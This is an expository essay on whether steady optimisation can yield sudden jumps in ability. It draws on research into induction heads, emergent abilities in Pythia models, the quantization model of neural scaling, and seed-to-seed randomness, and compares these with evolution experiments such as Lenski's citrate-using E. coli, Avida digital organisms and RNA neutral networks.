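No scheduled change in learning rate or weight penalty could explain the timing. The improvement was also large enough to make the overall loss briefly fall faster. That is unusual, because the overall loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that most individual abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it.

At the same time, the models developed induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let each token draw information from earlier ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. When tested on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley"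 had followed "Mrs" until then.

This takes two heads in different layers. One head gives each token information about the token before it, and the other uses that information to find where to copy from. Neither is much use for this without the other, which resembles the product ab in Saxe's network, where each layer learns slowly until the other has gained some strength.

Olsson and her colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. Models with a single layer can't combine two heads in this way, and they showed no sudden improvement. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one head could do both jobs, single-layer models improved too, and larger models improved earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. For the large models, the only evidence is that induction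 heads form at about the same time as the improvement, and this timing is imprecise because the researchers had just 15 saved versions of each model.

Smaller experiments have since examined the transition more closely. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its context. Then, as induction heads formed, its loss suddenly fell to near zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and found that movement along only three directions in its weights accounted for the transition. The training time before an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadrupled that time.

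The gain isn't always permanent. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* cites a 2023 finding that in-context learning can appear and later fade as training continues.

### Sudden abilities in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested for sudden changes in the Pythia models, a family of language models with versions, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size that started from different random weights.

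| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Complete the second copy of a sequence it has just seen |
| In-context repetition | Follow "atten" with "tion", as earlier in the text |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Pick the right one of two people named earlier in the sentence |

Each task was a single example with one correct next token. Baherwani and his colleagues counted an ability as having emerged if the model ranked that token first at the end of training, then found the earliest checkpoint at which it did so. Larger models acquired the abilities in more of their runs and, on average, earlier. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to copy in every run, but in some runs smaller models never did. Among models of the same size, the timing varied widely with the starting weights.

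Ranking a token first is all-or-nothing, which could create a jump by itself. Baherwani and his colleagues therefore also plotted the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In the runs they plotted, this probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

To look for the cause, the researchers then ran the same text through the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the later one, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. They did this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effects, excluding heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token of the text.

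Transplanting the attention patterns of all 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. The checkpoint's weights were unchanged, so apart from those patterns it already had most of what it needed to do the task. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Yudkowsky's missing gear, but no single head accounted for the gain. Copying, for example, needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. The transplants also went back only one checkpoint, so they do not show how long the other components had been in place.

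The Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how fast the probability rose. After the first few hundred steps, the developers saved a version of each model every 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens of training, and the probability could have risen quite smoothly in between. That interval is only 0.7% of the full run of 143,000 steps, but for an ability that appears around step 3,000, it is a third of the training so far. In-context repetition appeared early even in small models, so its rise may have been less abrupt than it looks on the plot.

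Measuring one example at a time also makes learning look more sudden. The same model learned different examples of the same task at different times, although the heads involved overlapped about five times as much as they would by chance. A test with a hundred copying problems would therefore show a more gradual rise than any one of them does.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In the first task, the model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even, so the model has to solve 16 of Barak's problems at once.

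The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came when the model learned to produce one of the new bits. In the case the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads went from attending about equally to all the input bits to concentrating on the right ones between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct positions, the plateaus vanished and the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each new bit depended on eight input bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps without the bonus, but finished learning in under 1,000 with it.

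The second task uses a row of coloured cells. One of 256 rules determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model sees successive states of the row and has to infer the rule. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As row length increased from four cells to 256, the loss developed a plateau followed by a sudden drop. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. The bonus for correct attention cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length.

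These experiments are especially relevant to whether steady optimisation can produce jumps, because the curve went from smooth to sudden while the learning rule and the type of network stayed the same. The rules that governed the cells were no more complicated in the long rows, but the model had to find the three cells that mattered among a larger number.

Changes to the architecture also affected the plateaus. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, and Baherwani and his colleagues suggested that each head searches separately for the right pattern. That guess fits poorly with the finding by Barak and his colleagues that wider networks gain little from parallel search, though Barak's group used different networks and a simpler task. Replacing attention with a fixed, learned way of mixing positions made the model about ten times faster on the bit task but worse on the coloured cells.

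It isn't clear how far these findings extend to frontier models. The largest Pythia model in the study had 410 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and the abilities it acquired were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues also noted that the attention patterns in their artificial tasks depend on position, while those of induction heads depend on content and may be learned differently.

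### Hidden progress and the reality of the jump

Still, each of these networks was changing before its score rose. If the internal change is gradual, one might conclude that the jump is only apparent, like the jumps that disappear under a smoother scoring rule.

The comparison fails for most of these cases. In Saxe's and Barak's networks, the plateau appears in the loss, the continuous quantity that training reduces. To see progress there, researchers had to measure something inside the network other than its performance. A network that has strengthened a pattern from a millionth to 1% of full strength has covered two-thirds of the distance to full strength on a logarithmic scale but removed only 2% of its error, so the improvement that follows is real for anyone who wants to use the network.

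Hidden progress shows that the optimiser was already making useful changes before the jump, so the jump doesn't require a lucky accident or a large rearrangement of the network in a single step. It also makes warning possible in principle. In the solvable network, the logarithm of u rises linearly during the plateau, so someone who could measure u early on could predict when the climb would happen.

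Measuring only the error gives less warning. Early in training, the error falls by a fraction of about 2u. With one hidden layer, s = 1 and a starting value of one millionth, an observer who can detect a 1% change in error will first see one at time 4.3, 1.5 units before the pattern reaches 10% of its strength. An observer who can detect a 0.01% change will see one at time 2.0. Each hundredfold improvement in precision therefore adds only 2.3 units of warning, about as long as the climb itself.

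In less tidy networks, it is hard to know what to measure. Nanda and his colleagues could track the circles through the plateau because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which five to look for. They wrote that they had no general way to predict when a sudden change would come. Barak and his colleagues measured how far a weight had moved, which requires no prior analysis of the finished network but shows only that a network is learning, not what it is learning. The problem may be worse in larger models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

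## When many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

A language model can gain individual abilities suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly, if that loss averages over many abilities that emerge at different times.

### From separate skills to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into an explanation of scaling laws. They made three assumptions:

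1. Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger or longer-trained model has simply got further down the list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law.

If k is a skill's place on the list, the third assumption means that the share of predictions that need it is

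p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each prediction needs only one skill, and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A model with the first n skills then still has the extra loss on every prediction that needs a later one. Its loss above the floor is therefore proportional to the sum of all the later frequencies, which is close to an integral:

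p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

This is a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). If a model instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the last skill it can learn from D examples is the one for which D × p_n equals that number, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Repeating the same text doesn't supply new rare skills, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text.

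Michaud and his colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 on the Pythia models. At that value, the most-used skill would matter for about 8% of predictions, the tenth for 0.65% and the hundredth for 0.05%. After the first few skills, no single jump would be visible in the total loss. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

### Evidence for and against

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 versions of the odd-or-even problem that Barak's group had studied, with frequencies that followed a power law. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, while the total loss fell smoothly. But the total fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than 0.29, because the networks learned many of the versions sooner than expected. Minniti,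 Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026) ran a similar experiment with 64 tasks and found that the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task.

These experiments show that sudden gains can add up to a smooth total, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data. The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. When Michaud and colleagues tracked about ten million tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most improved at several. They suggested that most predictions draw on several skills, but conceded that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual throughout.

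The check on the third assumption was inconclusive. The researchers sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same part of the network, and the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave −1.1 on artificial data with a known slope of −1.4.

Stronger evidence came from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token in a fixed set of passages. Typically the loss on a token stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. They fitted a logistic curve to each token's loss and recorded the midpoint. Many midpoints came early in training and progressively fewer came later, roughly following a power law.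 They then replaced every token's curve with one average shape, centred on that token's midpoint, and the sum still closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell. This also held across more than 110 runs in which they varied the amount of data and the size of the model, up to six billion parameters.

So the power law seems to come mainly from when tokens become learnable, and much less from the shape of each token's curve. The method is biased, because a logistic fit picks out one main drop even if a token has several. A token in one passage is also much narrower than a skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked at groups of related examples instead in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, and concluded that breakthroughs are frequent throughout training but disappear when researchers combine all the examples into one loss.

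The quantisation model isn't the only one that produces a power law in the total. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) derives one from a "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps. The quantisation model predicts that loss falls faster with model size than with training steps. The domino model predicts equal exponents for the two, which is closer to published results according to *Physics of Skill Learning*. Michaud and colleagues had found the published exponents too messy to decide the matter.

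The assumption that skills are independent looks weakest. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks at many points in training. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Tasks that combined two or more others, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", mostly came after their parts. Some of that order may arise simply because a mistake in any part makes the combined answer wrong. The order was also no longer consistent between models when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy.

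### Three ways to bring the jump back

Suppose a test gives equal weight to 1,000 skills, and a system masters each one instantly, at a random moment within 100 months. Each jump raises the average score by 0.1 percentage points. The system masters about ten skills in a typical month, give or take three, so the average rises by roughly one point a month. Even in its fastest month, the system would probably master fewer than 20 skills and gain less than two points.

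The curve is smooth only if the skills carry equal weight, arrive independently and are added together to give the score. If any of these conditions fails, the curve can jump again.

**One skill has a large weight.** If one skill counts for 30% of the total and the other 999 share the rest, the average rises by 0.7 points a month until that skill arrives, then gains 30 points at once, equal to about 43 months of progress. Test designers usually avoid such uneven weights, but skills can differ this much in practical value. Training loss would not reveal the jump, because it weights a skill by how often the text requires it. If one prediction in 100,000 needs a skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those predictions from 5 to 0, the overall loss falls by 0.00005, however valuable the skill is.

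**Many skills depend on one prerequisite.** Suppose the skills have equal weights again, but 300 of them depend on a single component. If that component is all they lack, all 300 start working when it arrives, and the average rises 30 points at once. If the system can only start learning them then, and acquires them over the next 30 months, the result is a trend break without a jump, as the average goes from rising 0.7 points a month to rising 1.7.

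Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks of this kind, each combining a pattern of its own with one that other tasks shared. On the task they examined most closely, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the task's own pattern, stayed there for a while, then dropped sharply when it learned the shared one. It levelled off at half a bit because the task's own pattern was enough to determine the answer half the time. In another experiment, they varied how often the combined tasks appeared in the training data relative to their prerequisites. At a ratio of 1.1 to one, the networks learned the prerequisites first, but at five to one they learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently by a direct route. A network may therefore be able to learn a task without a component that looks like a prerequisite for it.

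**A valuable task needs ten skills at once.** Suppose the skills again arrive independently, but the task requires ten particular ones. This is another form of Yudkowsky's missing gear, because the task stays impossible until the last of the ten arrives. The chance that all ten have arrived by month t is (t/100)¹⁰, which is 0.1% at month 50, 11% at month 80 and 50% at about month 93.

With many such tasks, each needing a different set of ten skills, the share the system can do rises steeply but smoothly, from 10% to 90% in about 20 months near the end of the period. For the total to jump, either one task must account for much of the value, or many tasks must share the same last missing skill as a prerequisite.

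### One draw at each size

A sudden gain between one model and the next larger one could also be luck. Michaud and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, since they had only one run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) investigated it by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

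The transformers were trained to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. There were 200 models of each size, and at many sizes they split into a group that usually succeeded and a group that nearly always failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

Suppose a model scores 90% if it has an ability and 0% if it doesn't, and larger models are more likely to have it.

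| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the ability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| One possible set of single runs | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 18 points at every step, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0 or 90. With these odds, 57% of such developers would see a single leap. Most of the others would see the ability appear, vanish in a larger model and then return. Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their own runs. With the same data and settings, they could show either a nearly straight line or a sudden breakthrough by choosing the random seed.

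All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. Averaging over seeds gives a smooth curve only if the odds of success change smoothly, and they did not always do so. Highly successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another, though most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. In an experiment on English grammar, even the average over 80 seeds jumped from near 0 to about 80% when sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data.

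Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random weights. They then trained it further on news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture of the two. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, one scoring near 0 and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version always scored at least about 25%. We can infer little about knowledge from the split, because the models near 0 had failed to answer in the required multiple-choice format. But the training losses formed a single smooth peak, which shows that models can differ sharply in an ability while their training loss barely differs.

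Wang and colleagues found much less randomness. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the same token fell at about the same time. But they measured predictions on text like the training text, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly tested abilities that the training data did not fully determine, such as adding longer numbers. Baherwani and colleagues found that even ordinary training can vary in the smaller Pythia models. On their artificial bit task, networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. How much luck affects the abilities of frontier models remains unclear.

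A developer who trains one very large model sees only one sample from the distribution of outcomes at that size. If 30% of runs would produce some dangerous ability, a single run will probably lack it, and a test that doesn't find it would be weak evidence about the next run. The developer would need nine independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the ability at least once.

### Could general ability jump?

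A smooth loss curve therefore can't rule out the kind of jump Yudkowsky described. An ability that text rarely calls for could be decisive in practice and appear suddenly without visibly changing the total loss. A capability index, which averages many benchmarks, can hide a jump in the same way. But Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since thousands of narrow abilities could each appear suddenly while general ability rose as steadily as Hanson expects.

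The quantisation model helps somewhat with forecasting. Scores on a benchmark should rise gradually if the skills it needs are spread along the list, and suddenly if it needs one skill or several close together. Michaud and colleagues suggested that one could predict when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. That estimate would not indicate what a model could do with the skill.

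Of the three conditions, a shared prerequisite is the most natural reason for general intelligence to jump, because it would raise many abilities together. A correlation between abilities isn't enough to establish a shared prerequisite, because larger models are better at most things and size could help each ability separately. A better test would compare many runs with the same size and data but different seeds. If planning, reasoning and learning from examples share a prerequisite, runs that lack one of these abilities should tend to lack the others, and all three should appear late in runs where the prerequisite appears late. Zhao and colleagues trained separate sets of models for their different tasks, so their results can't show whether abilities succeed or fail together.

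Researchers would then have to test the supposed prerequisite by intervening on the model. Removing it should damage all the abilities that depend on it. Adding it to an earlier version of the model should make those abilities all work at once if everything else they need is in place, or only make them easier to learn if it is not. Induction heads, which support in-context learning, are the best-studied candidate so far. But small two-layer models also have them and are nowhere near generally intelligent, so any decisive prerequisite must be something more than induction heads.

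The intervention would also have to work on models trained on different mixtures of data. The networks that Minniti and colleagues trained could learn a task directly when the data favoured it. If large models can do the same for reasoning or planning, general intelligence may not depend on any single component forming first.

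## Sudden change under steady selection: evolution experiments

Yudkowsky assumed that selection on the hominid line was roughly constant, but he had no measurements to support this. In evolution experiments, researchers can hold conditions constant for thousands of generations. They can also keep a record of the population as it evolves, then test which earlier changes a jump depended on.

### Twelve populations in one medium

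In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold until the food runs out. This growth takes about 6.64 generations (log₂ 100). The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

The medium contains a small amount of glucose for the bacteria to eat and twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the citrate to a 1950 recipe for a procedure in which it made penicillin more lethal. Later laboratories kept the recipe although they no longer needed so much citrate.

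The medium and the daily routine stay the same, and the bacteria change through ordinary mutations. The optimisation pressure is about as constant as it can be in an experiment on living things.

### One population starts to use citrate

For more than 31,000 generations, none of the twelve populations grew on citrate. By generation 31,500, one of them contained a few bacteria that could grow on it, very weakly. Their descendants became dominant after generation 33,000, and the size of that population increased several-fold. At the experiment's pace, the 1,500 generations from 31,500 to 33,000 take about seven and a half months, compared with well over a decade for the generations before them.

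*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) sequenced 29 bacteria from this population and divided the change into three stages. In potentiation, mutations build up that put the new trait within reach. In actualisation, a mutation first produces the trait, and in refinement, further mutations make it effective.

*E. coli* has a gene for CitT, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In the actualisation step, a copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and placed one copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

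The new arrangement had only a weak effect at first. When Blount and colleagues built it into a bacterium from the same lineage, the bacterium took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, and the experiment's daily cycle leaves less than 24. Even so, the altered bacterium had an advantage of about 1% over the original.

The large gain came with refinement. CitT can import citrate only by exporting another molecule, such as succinate. A later mutation switched on a second transporter, DctA, which recovers the succinate, so the cell could keep the exchange going and use all the citrate every day. Leon and colleagues attribute the population's growth to this mutation. Blount and colleagues had attributed it to extra copies of the CitT arrangement, and a strain to which they added many copies grew about as well as bacteria from generation 33,000.

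This population is a genuine case of what Yudkowsky claimed was possible. The pressure was steady, the genome changed one mutation at a time, and what the bacteria could do leapt. But the size of the leap owed a great deal to the surroundings. In a medium without citrate, the same mutations would have brought no new food and no larger population. (The surroundings also stopped being quite constant afterwards. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction*, report that the citrate users released other carbon compounds, which helped the non-users to survive alongside them for over 10,000 generations.)

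### Replaying evolution

The citrate trait might have appeared late because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or it might have depended on mutations that the population took thousands of generations to accumulate. To find out, the researchers revived bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain or 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, 13 of the 270 sampled bacteria gave rise to 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

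By then the population had split into three long-lived branches. In the branch where citrate use had originally evolved, 8 of 37 starting bacteria produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two preparatory mutations had occurred, one before the branches separated and another within the successful branch.

When citrate use re-evolved, the final mutation switched on the same gene in various ways, including duplications with different boundaries, insertions of mobile DNA and a large inversion. The mutation's effect depended on the rest of the genome. When Blount and colleagues gave bacteria many copies of the CitT arrangement, the ancestor grew slowly and erratically on citrate, but a bacterium from the successful branch grew well.

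### Why it took so long

Leon and colleagues measured what the first citrate mutation would have been worth at other times. They inserted a single copy of the CitT arrangement into the ancestor and into bacteria from throughout the first 31,500 generations, then grew each altered strain in competition with its unaltered version. Along the lineage that eventually used citrate, the effect changed sign twice:

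| Source of the bacteria | Effect of the citrate mutation on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor and two early samples | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The early benefit is uncertain because the interval extends to zero. If it was real, the first step towards using citrate was available from the start. But other mutations gave the early bacteria larger gains by improving their growth on glucose, and bacteria with those mutations would have driven weak citrate users extinct. The lineage then acquired mutations that made the citrate step harmful. By generation 29,000, later mutations had restored its benefit, and the gains still available on glucose had shrunk so much that a 2.4% benefit was larger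 than that of a typical successful mutation.

Some of the preparation for citrate use was a by-product of selection for something else. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux*, found that mutations in *gltA*, a gene for a metabolic enzyme, occurred both before and after the bacteria began to use citrate. The earlier mutation improves growth on acetate, which *E. coli* produces as it consumes glucose. Without that mutation, the CitT duplication is highly harmful even in the earliest known citrate user.

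Other laboratories have obtained strong citrate users within eight weeks by starving *E. coli* with citrate as the only remaining food. Even a very weak ability to use citrate is a great advantage there. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore came from the optimisation target as well as the trait's difficulty. Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that none of Lenski's other populations has produced a citrate user in the 20 years since the first one did.

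### The smooth fitness curve

Fitness in the same experiment followed a much smoother course. Researchers measure it by growing evolved bacteria together with the ancestor and comparing their growth rates. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps for about the first 2,000 generations, then continued to rise more and more slowly. Over longer periods it follows a power law with two fitted constants, a and b:

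w = (1 + bt)^a

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The curve has no upper limit, and when researchers fit it to only the earlier data, it predicts later fitness accurately.

The early steps reflect single mutations. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation*, identified one that inserts a single DNA letter near genes for building the cell wall. It raised fitness by about 5% and spread through its population between generations 500 and 1,500. If an advantageous mutation has no rivals and multiplies its carriers' odds by e^s in each generation, the carriers' share of the population, p, follows the logistic equation:

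dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

With a selection coefficient of s = 0.05, a mutation carried by one bacterium in a million takes about 230 generations to reach 10% of the population, and only 88 more to reach 90%. Average fitness barely rises in the first period and makes most of its gain in the second. In Saxe's network with one hidden layer, the strength of a pattern follows the same equation as the mutation's share of the population.

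In large populations of bacteria, several lineages with different useful mutations usually compete at once, and a mutation tends to raise fitness less when the bacteria carrying it are already fit. A simple model with these two features produces the power law.

The fitness curve did not show which mutations would matter most. When the citrate mutation arose, it raised fitness about half as much as the extra letter near the cell-wall genes, yet it led to a new food source and a much larger population. Someone using the power law could have predicted average fitness thousands of generations ahead without expecting any population to start using citrate.

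### Digital organisms

A simulation can record every ancestor, whereas experiments with bacteria preserve only samples. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The programs are built from 26 kinds of instruction. The first program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

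A program received extra processing time for performing any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree, and takes at least five uses of the one logical instruction available. The reward doubled with each additional use a function needed, so the simplest functions doubled a program's processing time and EQU multiplied it by 32.

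Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations with no reward for simpler functions failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. Selection did not preserve the simpler functions, so later mutations could not build on them. No single simpler function was essential, because at least one population evolved EQU in each of the 36 environments where one or two simpler functions went unrewarded.

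The first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations, and by a double mutation in the other four. In one lineage that the researchers followed in detail, the first EQU program had 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were essential to EQU, since replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed the function. Most of the 35 had come from earlier mutations, and 22 also served simpler functions.

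This complicates the test of imagining the last change undone. Undoing the last mutation would remove EQU, as expected of a threshold, but so would undoing any of more than two dozen earlier ones. EQU itself appeared at a threshold, but the lineage had already evolved a cascade of simpler, useful functions that led up to it.

Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in this lineage, 45 raised fitness when they occurred, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared, so this route to EQU depended on that mutation. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

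Yudkowsky's concession that every intermediate design has to be useful is therefore slightly too strong. A lineage can survive a harmful mutation if a helpful one follows quickly. However, Avida's programs reproduce asexually, which keeps a lucky combination of mutations together, whereas in a sexual species mixing genes can break it up.

The researchers built in the size of the fitness jump by rewarding EQU so richly, but they did not choose that one mutation would complete a function depending on dozens of instructions, or that the function would be out of reach without simpler ones to build on.

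### Drift along neutral networks

Simulations of RNA show that a plateau can also occur without any useful intermediate steps. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. Some bases pair up, which folds the chain into a shape. Many different sequences fold into the same shape, and those connected by single-base changes form what biologists call a neutral network. A population can drift through this network, so that its sequences keep changing while its shape and fitness stay the same.

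Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, worked out how all 4¹² (nearly 17 million) sequences of 12 bases fold. They found only 57 different folded structures, whose sequences formed 645 separate networks. That is about 11 networks per structure on average, so neutral drift by single mutations can reach only some of the sequences that share a structure.

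In *Continuity in evolution*, Fontana and Schuster (1998) simulated a population of about 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 bases long. A molecule replicated faster the closer its shape was to a target, and this rule never changed. The population's average distance from the target stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly.

Fontana and Schuster called a change of shape continuous if a single mutation often turns a sequence with the old shape into one with the new shape. Breaking up a short run of paired bases is usually continuous, because one mismatched base can be enough. Creating a long run all at once, or sliding one strand along another, is discontinuous, because several pairs have to change together. One mutation can trigger such a change only if the rest of the sequence already suits the new shape.

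During the plateaus, most sequences were more than one mutation away from a better shape, and the wait was mostly for drift to produce some that were closer. The simulation miscopied one base in a thousand, so if all errors were equally likely, a particular change to a particular base occurred about once in 3,000 copies. If every molecule had been one mutation away from a better shape, the right mutation would have appeared within a few rounds of replication. The population needed about 11 million copies to go through 42 changes of shape, an average of roughly 260,000 copies each.

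Barak's networks made hidden progress towards a solution throughout the plateau. Drift is a different sort of preparation, because selection on a neutral network does not favour sequences for being close to a better shape. The population may move away from one as easily as towards it. Drift can also be an inefficient search. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* describes an example with 17,557 connected sequences, where the expected share of the population at each sequence varies over seven orders of magnitude.

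In Fontana and Schuster's simulation, sudden gains in fitness did not always coincide with discontinuous changes in shape. Two sudden gains came from rapid series of continuous changes, each of which lengthened or shortened a run of base pairs. One discontinuous change in shape had no effect on fitness. A sudden rise in fitness therefore does not by itself show that the underlying design changed discontinuously.

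*Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) models a large population with rare mutations and finds that it normally evolves in plateaus and steps. The population spends most of its time near saddle points and moves quickly between them when a useful mutation takes over, much as Saxe's networks do. But this result depends on mutations being rare. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* points out that Lenski's experiment and many others clearly violate that condition, which helps to explain why their fitness curves become smooth.

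### Punctuated equilibrium

The same issue arises with fossils, over much longer periods. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species typically show little net change for most of their existence, which they called stasis. They argued that most change in form happens in comparatively brief episodes, when a geographically isolated population splits off as a new species. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium and contrasted it with the view that species gradually turn into other species.

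Defenders of gradual change replied that the fossil record is full of gaps. If a lineage changes gradually over a million years from which no rock survives, its fossils will seem to jump from one form to another. But *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* notes that gaps do not affect stasis, because a species that isn't changing looks the same on both sides of a gap. A long series of nearly identical fossils is therefore better evidence for Eldredge and Gould than a sudden change between two layers.

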